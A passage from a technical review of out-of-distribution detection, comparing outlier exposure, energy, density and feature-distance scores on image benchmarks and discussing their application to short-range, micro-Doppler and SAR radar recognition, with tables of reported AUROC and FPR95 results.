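Developers can also train the classifier to be unsure about images that belong to none of its classes. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, they add a second term to the training error:

(average of −log p_y(x) over familiar images) + λ (average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) over outlier images).

The first term is the usual loss, which is small when the correct class y has a high probability. The second, weighted by λ, is smallest when all K classes have the same probability. Energy fine-tuning instead adds a term that penalises familiar images with an energy above one limit and outlier images with an energy below another. This term controls the level of the logits, which ordinary training does not.

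Shah compared these methods on the apple leaves, using 1,600 general photographs as outliers. The table gives accuracy on the leaves, averaged over the five classes, and the AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar photographs, all in percent.

| Method | Outlier images in training | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy | no | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
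| Separate yes/no output per class | no | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | yes | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Replacing the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class helped considerably without any outlier images, because all five outputs can then be low at once. Energy fine-tuning helped more but lowered accuracy by about one point.

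The extra class probably did almost perfectly because the task was easy. Photographs of apple leaves look much alike, so a network can learn what the collection looks like and reject everything else. A diseased pear leaf from the same orchard would be a harder test. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

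Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on known classes when conditions change. Li and colleagues applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy on images of the ten known classes in altered conditions fell by more than 10%. A radar classifier affected in the same way would be better at rejecting unknown vehicles but worse at recognising known vehicles in new terrain.

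### Density models

A density model learns the probability density p(x) of the training images without labels. A detector can then flag images with a low density as unfamiliar. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave *higher* likelihoods to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A detector based on these likelihoods would have ranked the house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

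Nalisnick and colleagues pointed out that the pixel values in SVHN have roughly the same average as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so SVHN images lie near the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution. In high dimensions, the middle can have a high density and still contain almost no samples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density would be highest at the image with every value at zero. The log density there would be about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample, but samples would practically never come near it. Some researchers therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical, and flag values that are too high as well as too low. Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

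Other explanations concern what the models learn. Serrà and colleagues argued in 2019 that likelihood largely reflects how simple an image is, because smooth areas are easy to predict, and proposed correcting for the image's compressed file size. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) studied normalizing flows, which are density models that transform images into simple noise through reversible steps. They found that these models learn relations between neighbouring pixels that hold in photographs of almost anything.

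Li and colleagues think the problem would remain even with a perfect model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio of its density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among familiar ones, and a density model provides only the second. In their example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones come from the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers flags those far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong model that places the centre far to the left flags only large numbers, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The wrong model scores higher because its centre happens to be shifted away from the unfamiliar inputs, an error nobody could choose without knowing where those inputs lie.

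These explanations are compatible, and none implies that density models always fail. Some radar detectors use a related approach, in which a network reconstructs its input and the detector measures the error.

### How the benchmarks work

To compare scores fairly, researchers need to agree on the test images. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, pairs each set of familiar images with several sets of unfamiliar ones that share none of its classes. It divides the unfamiliar sets into "near" sets, which resemble the familiar images, and "far" sets, which don't. For CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-Hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,878), and the far sets show plants from iNaturalist, textures, and general photographs from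 OpenImage-O. OpenOOD reserves a further set of unfamiliar images for choosing a detector's settings.

Sets of unfamiliar images can contain familiar objects by mistake, and a detector then loses points for accepting them correctly. The images in NINCO were checked by eye to prevent this. Scores also depend on how results are averaged across sets. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that averaging the near sets and the far sets separately before combining them changed some CIFAR-100 results by more than one point.

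Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used OpenOOD to compare 11 earlier scores with their own Vendi Novelty Score, which measures how much an image would add to the variety of features within each class. The table shows FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over three networks trained on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis variant uses features scaled to length 1 and subtracts the distance to the average of all classes.

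| Score | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 51.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.5 | 62.4 | 41.1 | 27.5 | 47.2 |
| Mahalanobis variant | 83.2 | 49.8 | 18.6 | 41.6 | 32.2 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 76.1 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 28.6 |

The ranking depends on the test set. The nearest-neighbour score is the best of the four on textures and the worst on SSB-Hard, where even the new score accepts three quarters of the unfamiliar images. Pasarkar and Dieng designed the new score, which leads most of these columns, but they chose its settings using only familiar images and random noise, not the test sets. Progress on small images has been modest. On CIFAR-100, MSP, which dates from 2016, has an average AUROC of 78.6%, and the best of the 12 methods reaches 82.3%.

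### Accuracy is a poor guide to detection

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the common assumption that a more accurate classifier also gives better OOD scores. They used 56 networks of one design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Some were trained on blended or otherwise altered images, some on adversarial images, and some first learned general features without labels. The researchers applied 21 scores to each network and tested them on eight unfamiliar sets, including the five in the table above.

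Among networks less accurate than the standard version, which gets 76.2% of ImageNet's test images right, detection improved with accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38. Among more accurate networks it was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04. The decline among the more accurate networks is too slight to matter much, but accuracy beyond the standard level brought no general improvement in detection. The improvement among the less accurate networks is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because most of them had trained on adversarial images, which may have harmed accuracy and detection separately.

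Earlier studies had often found that the two improve together. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this finding to comparisons that covered few scores or mixed networks of different designs and sizes. They kept the design fixed to isolate the effect of training, which makes their result narrower. They report only a preliminary check on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

How well a score works depends on the network it is used with. The particular combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either explained by itself. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for another 34%. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but did better on the standard network than on many others. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, lost less than 2 points on average when the training changed.

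Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores suit a given network. They measured eight properties of its features, such as how tightly each class clusters, and used them to shortlist scores without needing any unfamiliar images. Compared with always using the best single score, this reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. That figure is based on choosing the best score on the shortlist, but a user without unfamiliar images would still have to guess which one that is.

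Krumpl and colleagues also examined whether the scores detect unfamiliar images or merely difficult ones. They divided the familiar test images into those that a network classified correctly and those it got wrong. The last column of the table shows how well each score distinguishes the two groups, as an average AUROC in percent.

| Score | Correctly classified against unfamiliar | Wrongly classified against unfamiliar | Correctly against wrongly classified |
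|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

MSP often flags familiar images as unfamiliar when the network misclassifies them. GRAM doesn't, but it is useless for finding those errors. A user who wants to catch mistakes of any kind may therefore prefer MSP, even though it is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

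Some developers use unfamiliar images to tune or train the score. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and pixel shift this way, and others have trained a small classifier to combine several scores. Developers usually then test the result on other images from the same unfamiliar set. Lee and Kang argue that this test is incomplete. For instance, a detector that has learned to recognise textures will do well on new textures without having learned anything about novelty in general.

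They measured this effect by holding out entire datasets. In the usual test, the detector is fitted to half of an unfamiliar set and tested on the other half. In the stricter test, it is fitted to the *other* unfamiliar sets and tested on the same images. The table gives AUROCs in percent for some of their detectors, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100. The detector with one constant is an exception in the first column of each pair, because Lee and Kang chose its constant on OpenOOD's reserved set, as developers normally do.

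| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 13 weights on summaries of the class distances | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| One weight per feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting one weight per feature appears to add 9.8 points, but the gain falls to 2.5 points when the dataset changes. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so fitting nothing would have worked better. Choosing a single constant on the reserved set did no harm.

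Lee and Kang attribute the effect to information about which known class an image resembles. If many texture images lie close to the class "honeycomb", a detector can learn to treat closeness to "honeycomb" as a sign of an unfamiliar image, which works for other textures but not for plants. To test this explanation, they gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap between the usual and the stricter test was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 16.8 and 6.8 points. Both detectors had the same amount of data and the same number of weights, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the difference.

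For detectors that compute a weighted sum, there is a formula for the gap. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image of the unfamiliar test set, measured in units of the spread within the groups. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the sets used for fitting. The separation between familiar and unfamiliar scores, in standard deviations, is ‖Δ‖ in the usual test and ‖Δ‖ cos θ in the stricter one, so the gap is

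‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

If ‖Δ‖ is 3 and θ is 60°, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5. If the scores have bell-shaped distributions, AUROC then falls from 98.3% to 85.6%. The formula is exact only if the familiar and unfamiliar groups have the same spread, but across 274 combinations of network and input, its predictions put the measured gaps in almost the correct order, with a correlation of 0.97.

This criticism applies only partly to Shah's results on apple leaves, because the outlier images and the test images came from different collections. But the familiar images all came from one collection, and a detector could still have learned to recognise that collection.

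### The argument that the scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make a broader objection that applies even when nobody has tuned a score on unfamiliar images. They argue that a logit score indicates whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and a feature score indicates whether the features are unusual, but neither directly indicates whether the input comes from another distribution. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs might classify an aeroplane confidently if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals.

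Logit scores can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, so a network should have low confidence on them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the logit scores reached an AUROC of about 60%. The networks were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar images, and the scores did no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

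Feature scores fail if training has not produced the right features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because separating cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. Even when useful features exist, the detector has no information about which ones they are. Using the unfamiliar images to select the best directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar set often made detection worse on another.

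Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on last-layer features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. On a difficult set its AUROC stayed below 95%, even with a very large network trained on images from across the internet. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems too strong, because a non-linear detector or one that also uses earlier layers might do better. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, combined several layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and they used the highest softmax probability as a measure of familiarity. With ImageNet's classes, adding earlier layers reduced the average FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0% in one version of CLIP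 and from 42.3% to 30.7% in another.

Another possible reply is to measure uncertainty better by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Li and colleagues answer that this disagreement disappears as the amount of familiar data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Their argument holds for the linear last layer they used to demonstrate it, but it is less convincing for whole networks. However many familiar images there are, they don't determine how a flexible network behaves on very different inputs, so separately trained networks could continue to disagree on those inputs.

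The most practical reply is that users often care less about where an input came from than about whether the answer is right. Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on familiar images. Li and colleagues themselves say that a classifier should ideally cope with mild changes in conditions instead of flagging them. But a score that flags unfamiliar conditions can't replace an estimate of accuracy. Rainey and colleagues found that the share of radar images flagged was not well correlated with accuracy. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against treating a low OOD score as proof that an input belongs to a known class, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless as warnings.

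### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is out-of-distribution detection learnable?* whether any algorithm could solve the problem in general. The algorithm trains only on labelled examples of the known classes. The rule it learns must then name a known class or reject each input, and some inputs come from an unfamiliar distribution. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error any available rule could achieve as the number of training examples grows, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

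Detection is provably not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, except with trivial sets of rules. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough to cause the failure. Suppose half of all familiar inputs fall in a certain region. In one case, 10% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar and none of them fall in that region. The best rule accepts everything there, since rejecting it would produce errors on 45% of all inputs. In another case, 90% are unfamiliar and all of them fall in the region. The best rule then rejects everything there, which produces errors on 5% of all inputs, while accepting it would produce errors on at least 90%. The training examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't tell which rule to use.

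Fang and colleagues also proved that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is not learnable if the range of possible inputs is infinite and the set of rules has limited flexibility and meets a further technical condition. They showed that detection without overlap can be learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the rules are flexible enough to draw almost any boundary. Digital photographs form a finite set, but even CIFAR-10's tiny format allows 256³⁰⁷² possible images, so a guarantee for unlimited training data is of little use with 50,000 examples.

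A detector can still work well on particular kinds of unfamiliar input, but its success depends on assumptions about those inputs that the familiar data can't confirm. Lee and Kang's results are a practical example, since their detectors in effect relied on new unfamiliar images resembling the old ones.

### From scores to alarms

A formula shows how the rarity of unfamiliar inputs affects the alarms. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the threshold flags a share d of those and a share a of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

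πd / [πd + (1 − π)a].

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 70% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. This is an FPR95 of 30%, which is better than most of the ImageNet results above. The detector flags 70 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 12.4% of its 565 alarms are correct. It accepts the other 9,435 inputs, including 30 unfamiliar ones.

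A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the detector flags only 70 familiar inputs, or 0.7%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it catches only 39 unfamiliar inputs, and 36% of its alarms are right, even though its AUROC is about 94%. For half of the alarms to be right, it would still have to catch 70 unfamiliar inputs.

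The number of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. If all 10,000 inputs were familiar and independent, the detector would raise about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of 22. A count of 565 is three standard deviations higher, which is good evidence that something has changed, even though seven out of eight alarms are false. Methods that estimate the error for a whole batch also gain precision by pooling many inputs, but they can't identify which inputs are unfamiliar.

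## Rejecting unfamiliar objects with radar

A radar that turns on the heating when someone is in a room should ignore a fan, but it should still recognise a person in a room missing from its training data. The fan belongs to a new class, while the person belongs to a known class under new conditions. Both can produce a high OOD score, so good results on one task don't guarantee good results on the other. Most radar experiments have tested whether the system rejects new classes.

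### How a short-range radar forms an image

A group at the Technical University of Munich has run several such experiments indoors. In the first, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, used a 60 GHz radar chip from Infineon, where Yavuz also works. The chip transmits chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily from 60.1 to 61.1 GHz. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen further. The difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the distance R of the object:

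f = 2RS/c,

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If a chirp lasts 64 microseconds, an object 3 metres away produces a difference of 312.5 kHz. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, then separates the echoes by distance in steps of 15 centimetres.

Each frame consists of 64 chirps, sent 0.39 milliseconds apart. The phase of an echo from a moving object changes from one chirp to the next, and a second Fourier transform converts this change into speed, in steps of about 10 centimetres per second. Between the two transforms, the program removes echoes from stationary objects. The result is a 64-by-64-pixel range-Doppler image, in which one axis shows distance, the other shows speed, and brightness shows the strength of the echo. The radar produces a new image every 50 milliseconds.

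A walking person is easy to see in such an image. A seated person may move only by breathing, and the chest moves far more slowly than 10 centimetres per second. The group's later detectors therefore add up many consecutive images before analysing them.

### Reconstruction error as an OOD score

An autoencoder is a network with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. Kahya and colleagues divided each image into quarters of 1,024 pixels and compressed each quarter to 128 numbers. They trained the autoencoder only on people, so they expected it to rebuild people well and other moving objects badly. The OOD score is the average squared error over the n pixels:

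S(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²,

where x_i is a pixel of the original image and x̂_i is the same pixel in the rebuilt one.

This expectation is reasonable, but training doesn't guarantee it. The training error depends only on images of people, and an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild them may also rebuild simpler patterns that weren't in its training data. Density models can fail similarly by assigning high likelihoods to unfamiliar, smooth photographs.

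In the first study, the known class was a walking person. The unfamiliar objects were a table fan, a remote-controlled toy car, two kinds of vacuum cleaner, and swinging plants, blinds, laundry and paper bags. The detector achieved its best AUROC, 90.72%, by applying a formula similar to the energy score to the encoder's output. This method did not use the decoder, which rebuilds the image.

### Sitting, standing and walking

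In *MCROOD* (2023), the same three researchers extended the method to three known activities. One encoder feeds three decoders, which learn to rebuild images of people sitting, standing and walking. The detector adds up 50 consecutive images, covering 2.5 seconds, and rejects the sum only if all three decoders rebuild it badly. The table compares its results, in percentages, with those of the Mahalanobis distance applied to a ResNet-50 classifier.

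| Known activity | AUROC, MCROOD | FPR95, MCROOD | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MCROOD on single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 97.45 | 12.93 | 97.18 | 9.95 | 12.69 |
| Standing | 92.13 | 50.94 | 90.35 | 33.11 | 20.73 |
| Walking | 96.58 | 13.91 | 82.81 | 53.21 | 89.43 |

MCROOD clearly outperforms the Mahalanobis distance for walking. For sitting and standing, their AUROCs are close, but the Mahalanobis distance accepts fewer objects at the 95% threshold. MCROOD takes 129 seconds to process the whole test set, compared with 3,121 seconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

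The AUROC of 12.69% on single images means that seated people usually had *larger* reconstruction errors than the objects. A likely reason is that a single image of a motionless person contains mostly noise, which an autoencoder can't compress, while a moving object produces a clear pattern. Part of the drop may also be due to a lack of retraining. Kahya and colleagues describe the networks in this comparison as the same ones, and if they didn't retrain them on single images, the images of people were also unlike the training data.

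The published figures are separate for each activity, so they understate how often the complete detector mistakes an object for a person. An object passes as a person if any of the three decoders accepts it. If each threshold accepts 95% of its own activity, the detector accepts at least 51% of the object images, because the standing decoder accepts that many by itself. The detector accepts up to 78% if no object image passes more than one test. With thresholds that accept 80% of each activity, the range falls to between 10% and 16%, but the detector rejects more images of people.

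The test set is also smaller than it seems. Its 16,050 images of objects, at 20 per second, cover only 13 minutes, or 321 separate periods of 2.5 seconds. They show nine kinds of object, so the results depend heavily on which nine the researchers chose.

### New rooms but the same people

Kahya and colleagues warn that networks for this kind of radar tend to learn the room itself, so they trained and tested in separate rooms. The first study used six rooms for training and four for testing, and the second used ten and six. These tests cover a known class under new conditions, because the detector had to accept people in rooms absent from its training data.

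Little else about the conditions varied. Four people supplied all the data in each study, and the group used one model of sensor throughout. A child, or an adult who moves unusually, could produce a large reconstruction error, and the detector would then classify them as an object. The AUROCs of 92% to 97% therefore measure how well the detector separates four particular adults from common household objects in new rooms, and how often it would overlook other people is unknown.

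Another failure occurred when a person and a moving object were both in view. The object's echoes dominated the image, so the MCROOD detector tended to reject the whole scene and would have reported an occupied room as empty. In *HOOD* (2023), Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach addressed this by training on scenes of people next to fans, lamps and a toy robot, and by summing 200 images, or 10 seconds of data. They never trained the network on objects without a person.

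Training used 14 rooms and testing used 14 others, again with four people. The AUROC was 95.7% for standing people and 93.0% for people sitting or lying down, with or without a moving object nearby. At the 95% threshold, the detector still accepted 24% of the object images as standing people and 34% as sitting or lying people. Some test objects were new, including a boiling kettle and running tap water, but the fans had already appeared in training beside a person.

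The group also ran live trials with people who had not taken part in the training, mounting the radar at heights between 1 and 2.5 metres. The trials included difficult cases, such as people holding their breath or sitting half-hidden behind a table. They address the main gap in the earlier tests, but the paper reports no error rates for them.

### Faces at 25 centimetres

The group then used reconstruction error on a harder problem, in which the unfamiliar inputs are also people. In Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues' *FOOD* (2024), the known faces belonged to the first three authors and the unfamiliar ones to 13 other people, and the AUROC was 98.50%. *FARE* (2025), by the same group, used five known faces and 11 unfamiliar ones. Each person sat 25 centimetres from the radar without glasses or anything else on the face.

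FARE first trains a classifier to tell the five known people apart. It then freezes the classifier and attaches to each layer a small autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the layer's features. The OOD score is the sum of the reconstruction errors. Using only the first layer gave an AUROC of 89.8%, and using all layers gave 96.9%. The classifier identified the known people correctly 99.3% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-34 was nearly as accurate, at 99.15%, but its confidence was higher for strangers than for known people more often than not, with AUROCs between 26% and 45%.

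Across all five people, FARE's FPR95 was 19.5%, so about one in five images of strangers was accepted as a known face. That error rate may be acceptable for the group's suggested application, a television that chooses programmes for the members of a household, but it would be too high for a lock.

Even these figures may be too favourable. The group recorded people in several rooms and on several days, but the paper doesn't say whether the test images of known people came from different recordings than the training images. Each stranger contributed about 2,000 images, which is less than one two-minute recording at the radar's usual rate, so the group probably recorded each stranger once, in one room and on one day. A detector could then reject strangers partly because their recordings were new. Radio fingerprinting networks that did well on one day's signals often failed on the next day's.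 A fair test of FARE would therefore need to include known people recorded on a day missing from the training data.

The same concern applies to the earlier study, which trained on 90% of the images of known faces and tested on the other 10%. Its result of 98.50% and FARE's 96.91% are evidence that the detectors can reject new faces, but they don't measure how often a known person would be rejected in a new room or on a later day.

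### Targets that differ only in their rotor blades

Air surveillance radars must also separate targets that look alike. A helicopter's echo has a Doppler shift from its overall movement, and its turning blades add smaller patterns around that shift, called the micro-Doppler signature. A part approaching at speed v changes the frequency by

f = 2v/λ,

where λ is the wavelength. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so a blade tip approaching at 200 metres per second raises the frequency by 6.7 kHz, and a tip moving away lowers it by the same amount.

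These patterns are often blurred. A surveillance radar keeps turning to cover the whole sky, so it can send only a few pulses at each target, and fewer pulses give a coarser measurement of speed. In *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022) simulated a radar that sends bursts of 64 pulses at 50,000 pulses per second. Each burst separates speeds in steps of about 23 metres per second, and each input consists of 64 bursts.

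The researchers simulated four classes of helicopter-like targets, with one, two, four or six blades. Only the number of blades differed systematically between classes, while blade size, rotor speed and overall speed varied within each. One class, or two combined, served as the known class, and the detector had to reject the others. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Input | One known class | Two known classes |
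|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | spectra | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| Local outlier factor | covariance matrices, ordinary reduction | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| Local outlier factor | covariance matrices, geometric reduction | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| Deep SVDD | spectra | 83.0 | 78.3 |
| Deep RPO | spectra | 83.6 | 78.1 |

The local outlier factor, the best of the simpler methods, checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. Deep SVDD trains a network to map all known examples close to one fixed point, then scores an input by its distance from that point. Deep RPO replaces this distance with deviations from the median along many random directions.

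The deep methods did best, by about 5 points, but the choice of input mattered much more for the simpler method. Its AUROC rose by almost 22 points when Bauw and colleagues replaced the spectra with covariance matrices, which describe how the strengths at different speeds vary together, and shortened them with a method suited to their geometry. The deep methods also had an advantage, because the researchers kept the version of each network with the best AUROC on a validation set, and computing an AUROC requires labelled examples of unfamiliar targets. A user without such examples would need another way to decide when to stop training.

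Unfamiliar targets that resemble known ones are difficult for other kinds of score too. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measured uncertainty by slightly changing a network's parameters and observing how its answers changed. The resulting scores separated many unknown inputs from known ones, but overlapped when the unknown inputs closely resembled a known class.

### The effect of a few labels

Bauw and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a few unfamiliar examples to the training data. The examples came from one of the other blade classes and equalled 1% of the training set. Without them, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 83.0%. This rose to 93.9% when the researchers labelled the examples as unfamiliar and trained the model to push them away from the fixed point, but fell to 80.8% when they treated the examples as members of the known class.

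The gain is partly due to the test, because one of its three unfamiliar classes also supplied the labelled examples. If all three were equally hard to reject at first, perfect rejection of that class alone would raise the average only to 88.7%. The other two therefore probably became easier to reject too. Adding rotated copies of the known signatures as artificial examples raised the AUROC further, to 95.1%.

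Without rotated copies, mislabelling lowered the deep methods' performance by 2 to 4 points, whether there were one or two known classes. These losses are smaller than the variation between runs, but performance fell in every one of these comparisons. A training set hand-labelled by operators could easily contain 1% wrong labels, and the experiment doesn't show what happens at higher rates.

All these tests concern new classes. The simulated radar was the same in training and testing, the targets covered the same range of speeds, and the inputs contained no weather or ground clutter. Bauw and colleagues say that fewer training examples and a lower or varying Doppler resolution would be more realistic.

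### Unknown vehicles in SAR images

Outlier exposure needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, and SAR developers rarely have images of the vehicles they want to reject. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, took the examples from images that were already available for another purpose. The method has two stages:

1. A network learns general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images from eight public collections. It learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images.
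2. A small classifier learns to recognise MSTAR vehicles from these features, with between 1 and 25 labelled images per type. The 100,000 images now serve as the outliers.

About 90% of the outlier images show ships, and none shows a vehicle from MSTAR. Even so, the features helped recognise the vehicles. With ten labelled images per type, accuracy averaged 9.8 points higher than that of the best networks trained from scratch. This gain is for known vehicles and does not measure how well the features help reject unknown ones.

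To test rejection, Inkawhich repeatedly chose seven of the ten MSTAR types at random as known classes and held out the other three as unfamiliar inputs. Other unfamiliar inputs included simulated vehicles on different backgrounds, random noise and handwritten digits. The table shows AUROCs in percent with 25 labelled images per type.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Without outlier images | With outlier images |
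|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |

The outlier images helped most with inputs that look least like MSTAR. Without these images, the classifier was usually more confident about random noise than about real vehicles. The images added only 2.3 points on the held-out vehicles, the most realistic test. Rejection was weakest with a single labelled image per type, where the AUROC was 56.0%, little better than guessing.

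The results for simulated vehicles suggest that the detector responds partly to the surroundings. Its AUROC is 10 points higher when the vehicles are on roads than when they are on grass, the terrain in MSTAR. The detector could also be rejecting the simulated images because they look artificial. Neither cue would help it reject an unknown vehicle that the same radar recorded in the same field, and only the held-out vehicles test that case.

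### Known vehicles at a new angle

The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists new target types and unseen imaging conditions among the things a recognition system must handle. Inkawhich examined whether one detector could handle both. He trained a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, then compared its scores for known vehicles at 15°, known vehicles at 30° and held-out vehicles at 15°.

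The known vehicles at 15° were fairly easy to separate from the held-out ones, but the classifier's confidence was similarly low for the known vehicles at 30° and the held-out vehicles. If these two groups had exactly the same scores, a threshold that rejected 80% of the held-out vehicles would also reject 80% of the known vehicles at 30°. Many of the rejected answers would have been right. In a separate test with four vehicle types and 25 labelled images of each, the classifier correctly identified 81.0% of the images at 30°.

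The radar's operator knows the depression angle, so a different threshold for each angle might help. Setting one for 30° would require some images of known vehicles at that angle, although they would not have to be in the training set. It would work only if known and unknown vehicles had different scores at 30°. Inkawhich's comparison doesn't show whether they do, because the unknown vehicles appeared only at 15°. Shaya's experiment with partly filled libraries, where unfamiliar angles led a network to name the wrong vehicles, suggests that any difference in scores would also depend on which vehicle types have training images at each angle.

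Other researchers have tried to detect changed conditions directly. Farzanullah, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC*, tested a detector for wireless networks that both communicate and sense their surroundings. Its unfamiliar inputs came from covariate shift, and it achieved an AUROC of 88%. In the Munich group's main task, by contrast, a person in a new room should *not* raise an alarm, so flagging the change of room would be an error.

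A classifier could instead adapt to new conditions using the unlabelled data it receives, but it would have to exclude new classes from that data. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) tested four such methods on artificially distorted photographs mixed with objects from new classes. The methods filtered out the new classes imperfectly and had difficulty combining good accuracy on known classes with reliable rejection of new ones. The results may differ for radar images, but a SAR system adapting to a new depression angle would also need to filter out new classes, and Inkawhich's scores show that such a filter could easily discard known vehicles along with unknown ones.

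## Estimating a ship detector's error as the sea changes

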